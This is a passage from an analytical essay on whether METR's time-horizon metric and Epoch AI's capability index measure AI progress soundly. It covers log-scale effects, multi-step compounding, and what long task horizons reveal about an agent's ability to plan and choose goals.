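In this form, ln h represents the model's ability and ln t represents the task's difficulty. If ability rises steadily, the horizon h grows exponentially. Lewis found that a model's horizon roughly doubles with each additional six percentage points of METR's tasks it passes. The same progress therefore looks steady on a chart of pass rates and exponential on a chart of horizons.

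Lewis also proposes a cause of the exponential that is unrelated to AI, which is that the time a person needs for a task may multiply with each step in difficulty. If each step makes a task take four times as long, a model that masters one more step each year would go from one-hour to four-hour to 16-hour tasks, even though it improved by the same amount each year. Studies of how long people take to answer test questions broadly support this, because the times vary by multiples rather than fixed amounts.

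The objection also applies to Epoch AI's index. It converts scores into capability with an S-shaped curve, on which going from 50% to 73% counts as much as going from 73% to 88%. Another curve might fit the benchmark scores equally well and make those steps unequal. Nguyen and Fithian's method relies on a similar choice of curve, though their finding that tasks barely get harder as their length increases from 2 to 30 minutes is an example of unequal units in METR's scale.

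The agreement between METR's time horizon and Epoch AI's index may be misleading. Both show faster progress from about 2024, when reasoning models appeared. But METR's suite combines one-step tasks with longer ones, and longer tasks can show larger differences between similar models. If a model's accuracy per step rises from 90% to 95%, its success on one-step tasks rises by five percentage points, while its success on ten-step tasks rises from 35% to 60%. Steady progress could therefore have looked like an acceleration as the best models moved from one-step tasks to longer ones. Lewis suspects a similar effect in Epoch AI's index, because its newer benchmarks also show larger differences between models. The evidence for this possible explanation is indirect.

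### What hours can still tell us

A time horizon can be useful without measuring capability. Someone deciding whether to give an agent a two-day job wants to know how likely the agent is to finish it. Employers pay for labour by the hour, and supervisors have to plan how often to check on agents. For these purposes, the difference between four-hour and eight-hour tasks matters a great deal, even if it represents a small step in ability.

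The claim that Opus 4.6 has an even chance of completing tasks more than twice as long as those on which Opus 4.5 has an even chance is clear, and it can be right or wrong. Calling Opus 4.6 "more than twice as capable" may have no clear meaning. The claim that horizons double every four months is also clear and can be right or wrong. It describes how quickly agents are taking on longer tasks of METR's kind, and Lewis's objection does not refute it.

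This defence works only if the claim is measured in hours and limited to similar tasks. Forecasting AGI in three years also requires assuming that some number of hours on software tasks corresponds to general intelligence. The chart can't show what that number is, and the results on judging arguments suggest that no such number exists for software tasks alone.

Time horizons are also an imperfect guide to economic effects. Lewis points out that agents changed the way many programmers work around the time of Claude Code and Opus 4.5, while the time horizon continued on its existing trend. People's habits and the software around the models may have mattered more than another doubling of the time horizon.

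### Fifty steps of what?

A fifty-step chain can require very different abilities, depending on how much of the work somebody has already done for the agent. The website that accepts blank passwords could lead to any of these requests:

| Request | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| "Make these fifty changes in this order" | Carry out a known plan |
| "Stop people logging in without a password" | Find a plan and carry it out |
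| "Decide what we should do about security" | Choose a goal, find a plan and carry it out |

The first ability, carrying out a known procedure, is the best established. With voting after every move, even a small model did this for more than a million steps. METR's long tasks and the AI Security Institute's Zero Energy exercise also require agents to find a plan, and the strongest agents now do so on tasks that would take people days. They do it best when they can judge the plan by a clear result, such as a passing test or access to a protected machine. In Epoch AI's experiment, agents had to invent a training method, and they found only a small part of the gain even though they had a score to improve.

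Long task horizons provide the weakest evidence about an agent's ability to choose the right goal. For example, an agent might complete fifty steps without error to strengthen a login page while the customer database is open to anyone. The system would still be insecure, but the agent's record would look as good as that of an agent that had picked the right problem.

Testing this third ability is slow because a person has to judge each result. Showing 90% reliability takes at least 29 successful runs on different tasks. If an expert needs a day to decide whether an agent chose a worthwhile goal and reached it, judging 29 runs takes almost six working weeks. The experts also have to agree on what was worth doing.
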